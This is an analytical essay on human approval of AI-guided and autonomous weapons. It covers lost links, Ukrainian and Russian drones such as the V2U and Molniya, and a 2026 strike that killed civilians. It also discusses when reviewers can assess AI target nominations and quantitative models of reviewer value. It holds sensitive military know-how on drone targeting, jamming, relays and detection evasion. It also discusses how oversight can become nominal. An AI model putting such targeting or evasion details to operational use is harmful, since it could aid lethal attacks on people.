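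The approval rule stops the AI from acting in the last row of the table. Suppose a munition loses its link on the way to the orchard, and its software detects that the launcher there has burned out but a second, intact one is 200 meters away. The munition has the fuel, camera and tracking program it needs to attack. Because no person has chosen the second launcher, however, it must fly home, crash, or circle while trying to regain contact. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links has the same effect for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

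### When an approval goes stale

Finding a target again is harder to classify. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a truck moving at 10 meters a second, and the munition then loses both its link and its view of the truck for 60 seconds. The truck may now be anywhere within 600 meters of where it was. More generally, the area in which a target may be is

*A* = π(*vt*)²

where *v* is its speed and *t* is the time since anyone last saw it. Here that comes to about 1.1 square kilometers. Because the time is squared, a two-minute loss gives 4.5 square kilometers.

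If the munition searches that area and identifies a truck as its target, no person has checked the identification. Its chance of being right depends on which other vehicles are nearby. If similar trucks are scattered at random, two to a square kilometer, the circle contains an average of 2.3 of them besides the right one. Software that could not tell them apart would pick the right truck about 40% of the time. After a 20-second loss, the circle would have a ninth of the area, and the software would pick the right truck about 88% of the time.

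Real searches can be easier. If the truck is on the only road in the area, the munition has to search 1.2 kilometers of road instead of a whole circle, and the truck's last heading narrows that further. Good software might also recognize the truck by a torn tarpaulin or an unusual load. But the officer's approval also rested on a judgment that few civilians were near the truck, and a minute later the right truck may be parked beside a farmhouse. Approval to strike a parked launcher stays valid longer, though people can still walk up to it.

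At the other extreme, a truck that passes behind a tree for two seconds moves 20 meters, and few people would want a second approval for that. The American rule sets no time limit, so a munition that finds the right truck after ten minutes still complies, because an operator selected that target. If it attacks the wrong truck, even after ten seconds, it has attacked something nobody selected. Compliance therefore depends on whether the software identified the truck correctly, which nobody could check at the time. A commander can reduce the problem by limiting how long and how far a weapon may search.

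### What AI guidance has added in Ukraine

Both armies have pursued machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Three estimates of what it adds differ widely:

| Source | With manual control | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bondar, March 2025 | 10–20% of drones hit | 70–80% hit |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% hit | 80% hit (a forecast) |
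| The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules | Not given | 2–4 times as effective, for 10% more cost |

Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Bondar's figures, which are for drones with autonomous navigation that no longer need constant manual control. Nover reports that the official gave the 2024 figures to Reuters. The head of The Fourth Law gave UNITED24 Media the company's own estimate.

The two sets of hit rates imply a gain of between 1.6-fold and eightfold. Some of the spread probably reflects differences in jamming by time and place. The software's true effect could be smaller, because the company sells the module and crews may save their guided drones for the clearest targets. Even so, the gain is probably large. A crew uses an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15% hit rate, and 1.3 at 75%. At the higher rate, the three to six people behind each small drone can hit several targets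 with the drones they once needed for one.

They can do this with a person still choosing the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Let *p* be the chance that the link lasts until an operator has chosen a target, and *q* the chance of a hit after that. The share of flights that end in a hit is then

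*p* × *q*

With manual steering, *q*, the chance of a hit once a person has chosen a target, is low because the link must last until impact. Suppose *p*, the chance that a person can choose a target, is 50%. If terminal guidance, which steers the drone in the final approach, raises *q* from 30% to 80%, hits rise from 15% to 40% of flights. A perfect tracker would raise them to only 50%, because on the other half of the flights nobody could choose a target.

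The same formula gives a rough idea of how many hits were lost by requiring approval. If 70% to 80% of guided drones hit, and an operator chose the target each time, the link must have lasted long enough on at least that share of flights. Dropping approval could have added hits on at most the remaining 20% to 30%. This estimate leaves out missions crews never attempted because they knew they would have no link. A weapon that chooses its own targets would add most on those missions, which are deep behind the front or under the heaviest jamming.

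### Weapons that choose without a link

Russia's V2U attack drone carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometers, and a gasoline version flies more than 100. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communications. The later drones therefore had no control signal to jam, and nobody could have approved a target in flight. The V2U navigates with a camera and a laser altimeter, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images.

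Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia's V2U loitering munition can "autonomously search for and select targets" (*Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, Long War Journal, 2025). Russia has reportedly sent it out in groups of two to about six. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the group selecting targets autonomously. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

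The evidence from 2026 is stronger. On July 6 a Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone chose its own final target. It was one of a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. Each carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, and the experts found images of the terrain on it, along with code listing the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

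The missing antennas show that nobody could have approved a target in flight, but a drone flying blindly to preset coordinates could also lack them. The code is better evidence that the drone selected its own target, though it comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, not the one that killed the three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Bondar nevertheless called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

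That same month Bondar and Mande had written for CSIS that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. The statement probably still holds by that demanding standard. In Zaporizhzhia the operators picked the gas station, and the software, apparently trained to recognize propane tanks, picked the object to hit. But the statement would be wrong if it meant that nobody has used a weapon that selects targets without a person, and Bondar and Mande later write in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The American definition also leaves the Zaporizhzhia case unclear, because the drone was semi-autonomous if the target was the gas station and the tank only its aim point, but autonomous if the target was the tank.

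Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, said a drone that chooses targets with no radio link had been tested in strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a developer's claim about a test in which drones had full authority to select and kill. Kyiv has not confirmed that test and officially fields no such weapon. In March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee drone can pick out a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot, even under jamming (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, 2026). Their account does not make clear whether a person chooses the target first.

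These weapons remain a small part of a war in which the two countries produce several million drones a year. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

### Limits that would remain without approval

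Removing the approval step does not help a drone that cannot steer past an obstacle. No one had to approve the Zaporizhzhia drone's choice, but it failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded short of the tanks.

Computing power limits the AI on board a weapon less than it used to. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer fits in a palm. TechSpot lists it at $249 and 67 trillion operations a second, which is ample for an object-detection program like YOLOv5. But the Jetson is far less powerful than the data-center hardware that runs the most capable AI models, so a cheap drone can recognize the shape of a truck much more easily than it can work out what the people around the truck are doing.

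The camera also limits what the AI can detect at a distance. A camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 1,155 meters at a distance of one kilometer. A seven-meter truck is then eight pixels long, and the drone has to close to 200 meters before the truck fills 39. A zoom lens helps but reduces the area the drone can search at once. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone operator as saying that the AI can spot a target a kilometer away when the operator may not see it at all. The video link may be part of the reason, because the software works on the camera's original picture while the operator sees one degraded by compression and interference.

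Cost matters most for the cheapest drones. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, so a $249 computer would raise the price by 83%. An army could buy eleven drones without the computer for the price of six with it, so the computer is worth buying only if it nearly doubles each drone's value. The Fourth Law's module raises the price by only 10%. This difference helps explain why software that follows a target chosen by a person spread first.

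### Keeping the link with cables and relays

A force that wants to keep human approval can also protect the link between the operator and the drone. Some drones unroll a fiber-optic cable as they fly. Radio jammers can't affect the cable, hills don't block it, and it carries clear video until impact, so the operator can approve an attack late in the flight and still call it off afterward. But the drone has to carry the cable, and CSIS notes that long cables add weight, reduce the payload and limit endurance. A drone with 20 kilometers of cable can't reach a target 30 kilometers away, and the cable can snag or break on the way.

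A relay drone flying high between the operator and the munition keeps the curvature of the Earth from blocking the signal. By the formula above, a relay at 500 meters can reach a munition flying at five meters from about 100 kilometers away, if no hills intervene. If the relay flies within five kilometers of the munition, its signal arrives at least 36 times as strong as one of equal power from 30 kilometers. But the relay has to stay in the air throughout the attack, and losing it cuts off every munition that depends on it. Satellite links remove the need for a relay drone but cost more. The reconnaissance version of the Molniya, with better optics and a satellite connection, costs about $5,000.

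All these radio links can reveal the people and equipment that use them. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has become proficient at striking antennas and satellite terminals. A drone that transmits is also easier to detect than a silent one. Three days before the gas station strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade the conventional drone detectors that provide early warning.

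Approval does not require constant transmission, however. A munition could fly silently to the orchard, climb until a relay can reach it, and send one picture, which would take 16 seconds over the poor link described earlier. It could then listen without transmitting while an officer spends 30 seconds reviewing the picture. The defenders could still detect the short signal and shoot at the munition as it circled, and the officer would have to decide from a single picture.

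## Which AI recommendations a person can assess

An officer can usually assess an AI's recommendation to strike a launcher when it comes with a clear picture, but may have no way to assess one based on a score that marks a man as a militant. The officer can therefore supervise only the launcher recommendation, even if both are equally accurate.

### Refusing or deferring

This difference leads to an argument about what approval can achieve:

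1. Supervising an AI means being able to reject its wrong outputs for good reason.
2. A person can do that only if the outputs are assessable, so that the person can tell wrong ones from right ones.
3. Some of the AI's outputs are not assessable.
4. Faced with such an output, the reviewer must either refuse it or defer to it.
5. Refusing wastes the AI's advantage over the reviewer, and deferring makes the supervision nominal.

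Reviewers must reject nominations for good reason, because random rejections don't lower the error rate. If ten of 100 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects ten at random stops, on average, one bad attack and nine good ones, and a tenth of the remaining attacks are still wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They warn that a person whose only job is to approve a computed decision adds "a veneer of human oversight". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a related idea from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, that meaningful human control requires a decision process that responds to reasons for and against acting. A reviewer who would approve any target on the screen does not meet that requirement.

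Suppose the AI nominates 60 vehicles that show clearly on video and 40 buildings picked out from patterns in radio traffic that the reviewer cannot judge. A reviewer who refuses all 40 buildings gets no more from this AI than from a much simpler program that only recognizes vehicles. One who defers to the AI approves 40 attacks without checking them. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, such reviewers remain "legally responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent".

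Reviewers who cannot assess a nomination can sometimes send a drone to look at the building, which takes time but may show them enough to decide. They may also be able to judge a different part of the decision. An officer who cannot tell whether a man belongs to an armed group can still see children in the courtyard and reject the attack for that reason. The officer is then checking the risk to civilians but not the choice of target.

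Deferring to the AI can also be sensible if it is very accurate. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that it is hard to justify keeping a person in the loop for safety if the weapon works better without one. This does not refute the argument, which is about whether the person is supervising, not whether the attacks turn out well.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

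*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that militaries want AI partly because people cannot review the volume of data that modern sensors collect. Davidovic adds that AI can use patterns people cannot recognize. People may still be able to check an output that they could not have produced themselves.

People can sometimes check an answer that they would struggle to find themselves. Most people would need a long time to find two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051, but they could check the answer, 83 × 97, in under a minute. An analyst might need ten hours to watch ten hours of drone video, while software that finds a tank under some trees can show the analyst the 20 seconds in which it appears. Once the analyst knows where to look, the gun barrel may be easy to see. The software is far better than the analyst at searching, and none of that advantage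 is lost by requiring the analyst's approval.

This works because one small piece of evidence settles the question. An inference about a person often has no such piece. Suppose software has 200 clues that a man belongs to an armed group, such as whom he calls and where his phone spends the night, and each clue is only slightly more common among members than among other people. If each multiplies the odds of membership by 1.03, and the clues are independent, then

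odds after = odds before × 1.03²⁰⁰

Together, the 200 clues multiply the odds by about 370. If one man in 100 in the district is a member, the probability that this man is one rises from 1% to 79%. But if a reviewer has time to read only ten of the clues, those ten multiply the odds by 1.34, which raises the probability to about 1.3%. No other ten clues would raise it much more, so the reviewer cannot confirm the result by reading a sample.

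The reviewer also cannot easily tell whether the clues are independent. If half of them repeat the other half, perhaps because two databases recorded the same calls, the true probability is 16%. The software would still display 79% if its designers had treated all 200 clues as separate evidence.

Easy checks have limits too. An inflatable decoy can look like a tank to both the software and the analyst. Some sensors produce signals that people cannot read as pictures, so the analyst may not see a tank that the software detects under a camouflage net. Checking a nomination also does not show the analyst what the software failed to mark, such as a family sheltering behind the tank.

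### How checkable the main kinds of output are

The grades below are rough and assume that the reviewer has a few minutes.

| Output | What could show that it is wrong | What the reviewer usually has | How checkable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of an object | A clear view, or the wreckage afterward | A picture | High if the picture is good, lower for decoys |
| Identity of a person | A distinctive mark, or someone who knows the person | Photographs or a voice recording | Moderate up close, low from a distance |
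| Membership of a group, or intent | Documents, or what the person later does | A score and some of the clues | Low |
| Expected civilian harm | A count of the people present | Recent images and estimates of who lives there | Moderate for the inputs, low for the total |
| Plan for a whole campaign | The course of the war | Supply figures, maps and experience | High for some parts, low for the whole |

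An AI's identification of a person is harder to check than its identification of a vehicle. If a face-recognition program wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, searching for one man in a city of 500,000 would produce about 50 false matches, and these would tend to be the residents who look most like him. The reviewer therefore has to compare photographs of strangers who look alike, which people often get wrong.

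Membership in an armed group is harder still to assess because reviewers may never find out whether they were right. A drone can film the wreckage after a strike on a launcher, so a reviewer who was wrong can learn from it, but after a strike on a suspected militant there may be no further evidence either way. Intent is also hard to assess because a person may not yet have decided what to do.

An estimate of civilian harm combines facts that a reviewer can check with a total that is much harder to judge. The reviewer can check how recent the photographs of the building are and whether it is a school. But if the software reports three expected deaths, that could mean three almost certain deaths or a 10% chance of 30. Neither a strike that killed nobody nor one that killed 30 would show that the estimate was wrong. The law of war then requires a judgment, which measurement alone cannot settle,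 about whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

People disagree about whether these estimates protect civilians in practice. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts supporters' claims of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza that these systems encouraged people to rely on unverified outputs.

A campaign plan is the hardest recommendation to check as a whole. Staff officers can work out whether the trucks carry enough fuel or a bridge will bear a tank. But they can't be sure the enemy will retreat once the bridge falls, because that depends on decisions the enemy has not made, and nobody can fight the same war twice to compare two plans. Wargames help, but they also rely on assumptions about the enemy. Commanders already had this difficulty with plans from human staffs.

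*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that AI support can erode what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, which develops through practice. It also warns that staffs who all use the same models could lose the variety of thinking that lets someone notice what the models miss. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, officers will become able to assess fewer plans even if the software never changes.

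### Stanislav Petrov's reasons

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet computers working from satellite data reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview 30 years later, Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had caused the satellite to register a missile.

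Petrov's reasons came from outside the computer's calculation. He believed that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because an attacker would want to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used. Analysis of infrared light could not have produced that judgment about strategy. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and a separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles.

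The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, and Petrov became more suspicious because the result looked too clean. Checks that use the same satellite data are not independent, so a reflection that passes one may pass many others. If 28 checks were independent and each caught half of all false alarms, only one false alarm in 268 million would pass them all.

Petrov also gave weight to the ground radars, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). The radars showed no missiles, but in the first minutes they would have shown none even in a real attack, because radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that satellites could give warning of a launch from the American interior tens of minutes before Russian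 radars could. Later, the lack of radar detections would have been much stronger evidence against an attack. If the radars should by then have detected 90% of real attacks, an officer who had started at even odds could have lowered the probability of an attack to about 9%.

Petrov had to decide before then. The display rated the alarm's reliability as "highest", but he put his own confidence at only 50-50 and acted on that. He was also lucky that no rule limited how long he could think, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to object to a shot. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. Even that might not have led to war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation.

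American officers had a more dependable way to check their warnings. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack into a warning computer. Forden and colleagues recount that US leaders followed the standard procedure and checked the raw data from their satellites, none of which showed a launch. The next year, a faulty chip caused displays to show random numbers of missiles, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the raw data again showed the alarm was false. Reviewers in both cases did not need Petrov's instincts, because the procedure gave them data that the fault had not affected.

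Raw data would have helped less in Petrov's case, because the misleading light was in the data itself. A second satellite at a different angle would have been a better check. Forden and colleagues note that two satellites viewing the United States from different positions are much less likely to report the same reflection at once.

### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Designers can try to make an output easier to judge by adding an explanation or a confidence score. An explanation helps most when it points the reviewer to evidence they can examine independently, for example by drawing a box around a gun barrel or giving the date of a satellite image.

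The source of an AI's information may matter as much as its reasoning. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst using AI wrongly concluded that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. How the analyst used the AI is not publicly known. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. A commander who could see the source of each claim about the cargo could at least have checked those sources.

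Other explanations only describe how the AI reached its answer. A heat map, for example, colors the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. If the AI labels a grain truck as a launcher because the truck has a long, tilted bed, the map will highlight the bed. The map may be accurate, but a correctly labeled launcher could produce much the same map. An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong.

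Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but a persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached the answer. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent AI systems increasingly solve hard problems without reasoning that people can read.

Davidovic argues that testing can lead developers to hide details that operators may need. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when operators reject correct outputs, the developers often change what the screen shows. In one of her imagined cases, testers distrust a targeting program whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then accept more of the program's correct answers. This makes the system more accurate in the test, but if the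 object is one day a real school bus, the operator will not see the detail that might have prompted a second look.

Confidence scores have a more basic limit. A score is calibrated if, for every value *s*,

P(output is correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Among 100 nominations with a calibrated score of 90%, about ten will be wrong. A reviewer can use the scores to decide which nominations to examine first, and can reasonably be more cautious about a score of 60% than one of 90%. But the reviewer needs other evidence to find the ten or so wrong nominations, because all 100 have the same score.

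A reviewer who approves every recommendation scored above 90% and rejects the rest adds no judgment beyond that of the person who chose the threshold, and software could apply the same rule faster. The scores can also stop being calibrated when conditions change. A program tested on desert vehicles in summer may give high scores to the wrong objects in a snowy orchard, and the reviewer cannot tell from the score that this has happened.

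### Relying on instruments and experts

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in MIT Technology Review in April 2026 that human oversight of AI in war may be an illusion. Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what an overseer can understand before an attack. Maoz thinks closing this gap requires research into how AI works internally, including with methods that scientists developed to study human intentions.

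In an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf similarly called the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" if the person only rubber-stamps the output. Dorsey (2026) likewise objects in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from tools already helping to select, identify, prioritize and validate targets. If the same software proposes a target and validates it, a reviewer may mistake the validation for a second opinion.

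Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that working through a targeting interface narrows users' moral judgment to the options and categories it presents. An officer could then check every item on the screen correctly without ever asking whether the attack should happen.

*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, argues that officers have never needed to understand how their weapons work inside. A naval officer who authorizes a Tomahawk strike need not understand the missile's guidance algorithm, but must know how the missile performs and how it can fail. Human targeting staffs are opaque too, since analysts piece together fragments of intercepted messages and commanders read simplified slides. The reply proposes testing each AI component against human performance under realistic conditions and publishing its error rates.

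Everyday instruments support part of this reply. Manheim and Homewood point out that a speedometer helps a driver oversee the car because it measures speed more accurately than human perception does. Few drivers could explain how a speedometer works, but they can rely on it because engineers have tested such instruments against known speeds, and because a reading of 20 on a fast highway would look wrong. This is compatible with the argument from assessability, which requires only that a person be able to recognize wrong outputs, even without understanding the mechanism.

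Testing works best where someone can establish the right answer. Engineers can park 1,000 vehicles in fields and count how many a program mislabels. Secret membership of an armed group can't be checked this way, so the answers used in the test may come from earlier judgments by intelligence officers. If those officers were wrong about one man in five, a program that reproduced all their labels would score 100% while being wrong about one man in five.

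Human experts make the same mistakes, but an officer can question them. An analyst who is asked "How do you know?" may admit that the only informant had a grudge. Analysts also differ from one another, so a colleague may catch an error, while copies of one program will repeat it wherever the same conditions arise. These advantages disappear if nobody has time to ask. A person could have judged the target to be wrong in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. According to the reply, human analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved it, although openly available satellite images showed a sports field beside the building.

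Under the reply's proposal, officers would be accountable for deploying a system whose performance they know. This safeguard is much stronger for vehicle recognition than for inferred membership, where the published error rate may be wrong. In both cases, the officer exercises judgment when deciding to use the system, before any particular nomination appears. Under this proposal, the later approval step therefore adds little when a reviewer cannot assess the nomination, which is close to what Maoz claimed.

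## How much a more accurate AI adds when a person must approve

An AI that nominates valid targets 99% of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that does so 90% of the time. If a person must approve each attack, the force gets only part of that improvement, because the reviewer was already catching some of the mistakes and will still reject some valid targets.

### A thousand nominations

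The precision of an AI, *p*, is the share of its nominations that are valid targets. Let the reviewer approve a share *h* of the valid nominations and reject a share *r* of the invalid ones. Out of *N* nominations, the reviewer stops *N*(1 − *p*)*r* wrong attacks and blocks *Np*(1 − *h*) valid ones. With 1,000 nominations, *h* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, the results are:

| | Precision 90% | Precision 99% |
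|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks the reviewer stops | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 40 | 4 |
| Valid attacks the reviewer blocks | 90 | 99 |
| Valid attacks that go ahead | 810 | 891 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. But with the better AI, the reviewer has only ten errors to catch and 990 valid targets they could reject by mistake, so they block 16.5 valid attacks for each wrong one they stop, up from 1.5.

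Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong attack is. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong attack and *V* the value of a valid one, in the same units. Review saves *N*(1 − *p*)*rC* and gives up *Np*(1 − *h*)*V*, so it pays when

*C* / *V* > *p*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *p*)*r*)

The right-hand side is 1.5 at 90% precision and 16.5 at 99%. A commander who thinks one wrong attack cancels out ten valid ones should therefore keep this reviewer if the AI is 90% precise, but not if it is 99% precise.

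The reviewer may also get worse at catching errors as the AI improves. Engineers tend to remove the obvious errors first, such as tractors labeled as tanks, and the ones that remain may be good decoys that fool people too. If *r* falls to 0.1, the break-even ratio at 99% precision rises to 99. The reviewer then rejects a tenth of the invalid nominations and a tenth of the valid ones, which is no better than rejecting at random. If the harm from a wrong attack is less than the benefit of 99 valid ones, the commander does better with no review. If the harm is greater, attacking the AI's nominations does more harm than good on average, and the commander does better to attack none of them.

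### Why a high moral cost can still justify review

Many people would say that killing a family by mistake is worse than letting 16 launchers escape. Suppose a wrong attack does as much harm as 100 valid ones do good. At 99% precision without review, 990 valid attacks and ten wrong ones produce a net loss equal to ten valid attacks. With the original reviewer, who catches 60% of errors, the result is a net gain equal to 491 valid attacks, so the weapon is worth using only with review.

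At 90% precision the same moral weighting leads elsewhere. Even with review, 40 wrong attacks go ahead and cost far more than the 810 valid ones are worth. The commander should not use this AI for such attacks at all. In general, refusing every nomination beats reviewing them when

*C* / *V* > *ph* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

which is about 20 at 90% precision and 223 at 99%. Review is the best of the three policies between 1.5 and 20 with the weaker AI, and between 16.5 and 223 with the stronger one. A high moral cost is therefore a reason to demand a reviewer and an accurate AI together.

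The ratio is an average over wrong attacks that differ widely in harm. A wrong attack on an inflatable decoy only wastes a munition. If one wrong attack in ten kills civilians and the others do almost no harm, the average reaches 16.5 only if each attack that kills civilians counts as much as 165 valid attacks. But reviewers may be best at catching the worst errors, since children in a courtyard are easier to see than a mistaken vehicle type, in which case 60% understates the share of harm they prevent. A valid attack can also save lives, because a launcher that survives may fire on a town.

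Blocking a valid attack does not always mean losing the target. If half of the blocked targets come up again and the reviewer then approves them, the break-even ratio at 99% precision drops from 16.5 to 8.25. Counting the reviewer's time, which the model leaves out, would raise the ratio. Someone who believes that no number of military gains can offset a wrongful death will reject the ratio, but would still care how many wrongful attacks were stopped and how many valid ones were blocked.

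### How approval scales the benefit of a better AI

Without a reviewer, raising precision from 90% to 99% gives 90 more valid attacks and 90 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 nominations. With a reviewer, it gives 81 more valid attacks and 36 fewer wrong ones, because review scales the gain in valid attacks by *h* and the reduction in wrong ones by 1 − *r*. Only the smaller gain in valid attacks is a real loss, since the reviewer was already stopping the other 54 wrong attacks.

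A better AI may also find valid targets that the old one missed, and the force attacks only the share *h* that the reviewer approves. If the AI finds 100 more and *h* is 90%, the force gains 90 attacks. But *h* is zero for targets that the reviewer cannot assess and therefore refuses. If 40 of the 100 are of this kind, the force gains only 54 attacks, which is 90% of the other 60. An even better AI that found 400 more targets the reviewer cannot assess would add no attacks. If the reviewer instead approved all such targets on trust, *h* would be 1 and *r* would be zero for them, the same as having no reviewer.

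### Sensitivity and threshold

The numbers *h* and *r* depend on both how well a reviewer can tell valid nominations from invalid ones and how readily the reviewer approves them. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology and radar engineering, separates the two. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how well people detect an AI's errors.

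Imagine that the reviewer's evidence about each nomination adds up to a single score. Valid nominations score higher on average, but both groups vary along bell curves of the same width, and the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer approves every nomination that scores above some threshold. In terms of the approval model,

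*d′* = *z*(*h*) + *z*(*r*)

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. A reviewer with *h* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6 has a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. If *r* is 0.1, the two terms cancel and *d′* is zero.

Better training or a clearer picture can raise *d′*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens, too little viewing time and lapses of attention among the reasons overseers miss what they need to see. Moving the threshold leaves *d′* unchanged and trades one kind of error for the other. If the reviewer above became strict enough to reject 90% of invalid nominations, they would approve only 60% of valid ones.

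The best threshold depends on the AI. Adapting a formula from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the reviewer should approve when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a valid target as from an invalid one, where

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C* / *V*)

If a wrong attack is as bad as losing ten valid ones, the best approval threshold, β, is about 1.1 when the AI's precision is 90% but only 0.1 when it is 99%. At 99% precision, a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 should approve about 99% of valid nominations and reject only 23% of invalid ones. Per 1,000 nominations, this stops about two wrong attacks and blocks about 12 valid ones, for a net gain worth roughly 12 valid attacks. If the reviewer instead kept approving 90% of valid nominations and rejecting 60% of invalid ones, the result would be a net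 loss worth 39 valid attacks.

This softens the earlier advice to do without the reviewer. A reviewer who can tell good nominations from bad at all, and who sets the right threshold, never does more harm than good, apart from the time review takes. But the gain is small, and the reviewer has to know how accurate the AI is and adjust when it improves. This reviewer also approves about 986 of every 1,000 nominations, so an inspector who saw only the approval rate could not tell whether the reviewer was exercising judgment or rubber-stamping.

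### Adding the person's evidence to the AI's

So far the AI has only supplied the list, and the reviewer has judged what was on it. A person might also combine their own evidence with the strength of the AI's. If the two sources err independently, the highest sensitivity they can reach together is

*d′* = √(*d′*²(person) + *d′*²(AI))

A person at 1 and an AI at 3 can therefore reach √10, or 3.16, but only if the decision-maker gives the AI's score three times the weight of the person's. If they weight the two equally, the averages for valid and invalid targets are 1 + 3 = 4 units apart and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √2. That gives 4/√2, or 2.83, which is worse than the AI's 3 alone.

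The next table shows what this means for 1,000 objects, half of them valid targets, if both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Who judges | *d′* | Wrong judgments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.00 | 309 |
| AI alone | 3.00 | 67 |
| Both, with the best weights | 3.16 | 57 |
| Both, with equal weights | 2.83 | 79 |

Even combining the human's and the AI's judgments perfectly removes only ten of the AI's 67 errors, and weighting them equally, the most natural compromise, adds 12. Equal weighting does worse than the better judge alone whenever the weaker judge has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) describe a similar pattern in pairs of people who talked over their disagreements about faint patterns on a screen. Partners of similar ability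 did better than the better of the two alone, while badly matched partners did not. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) found the same difference, with the dividing line at around 40%, when partners could communicate only by pushing on linked handles. Both studies paired people with each other, and people may defer to a machine more or less than to another person.

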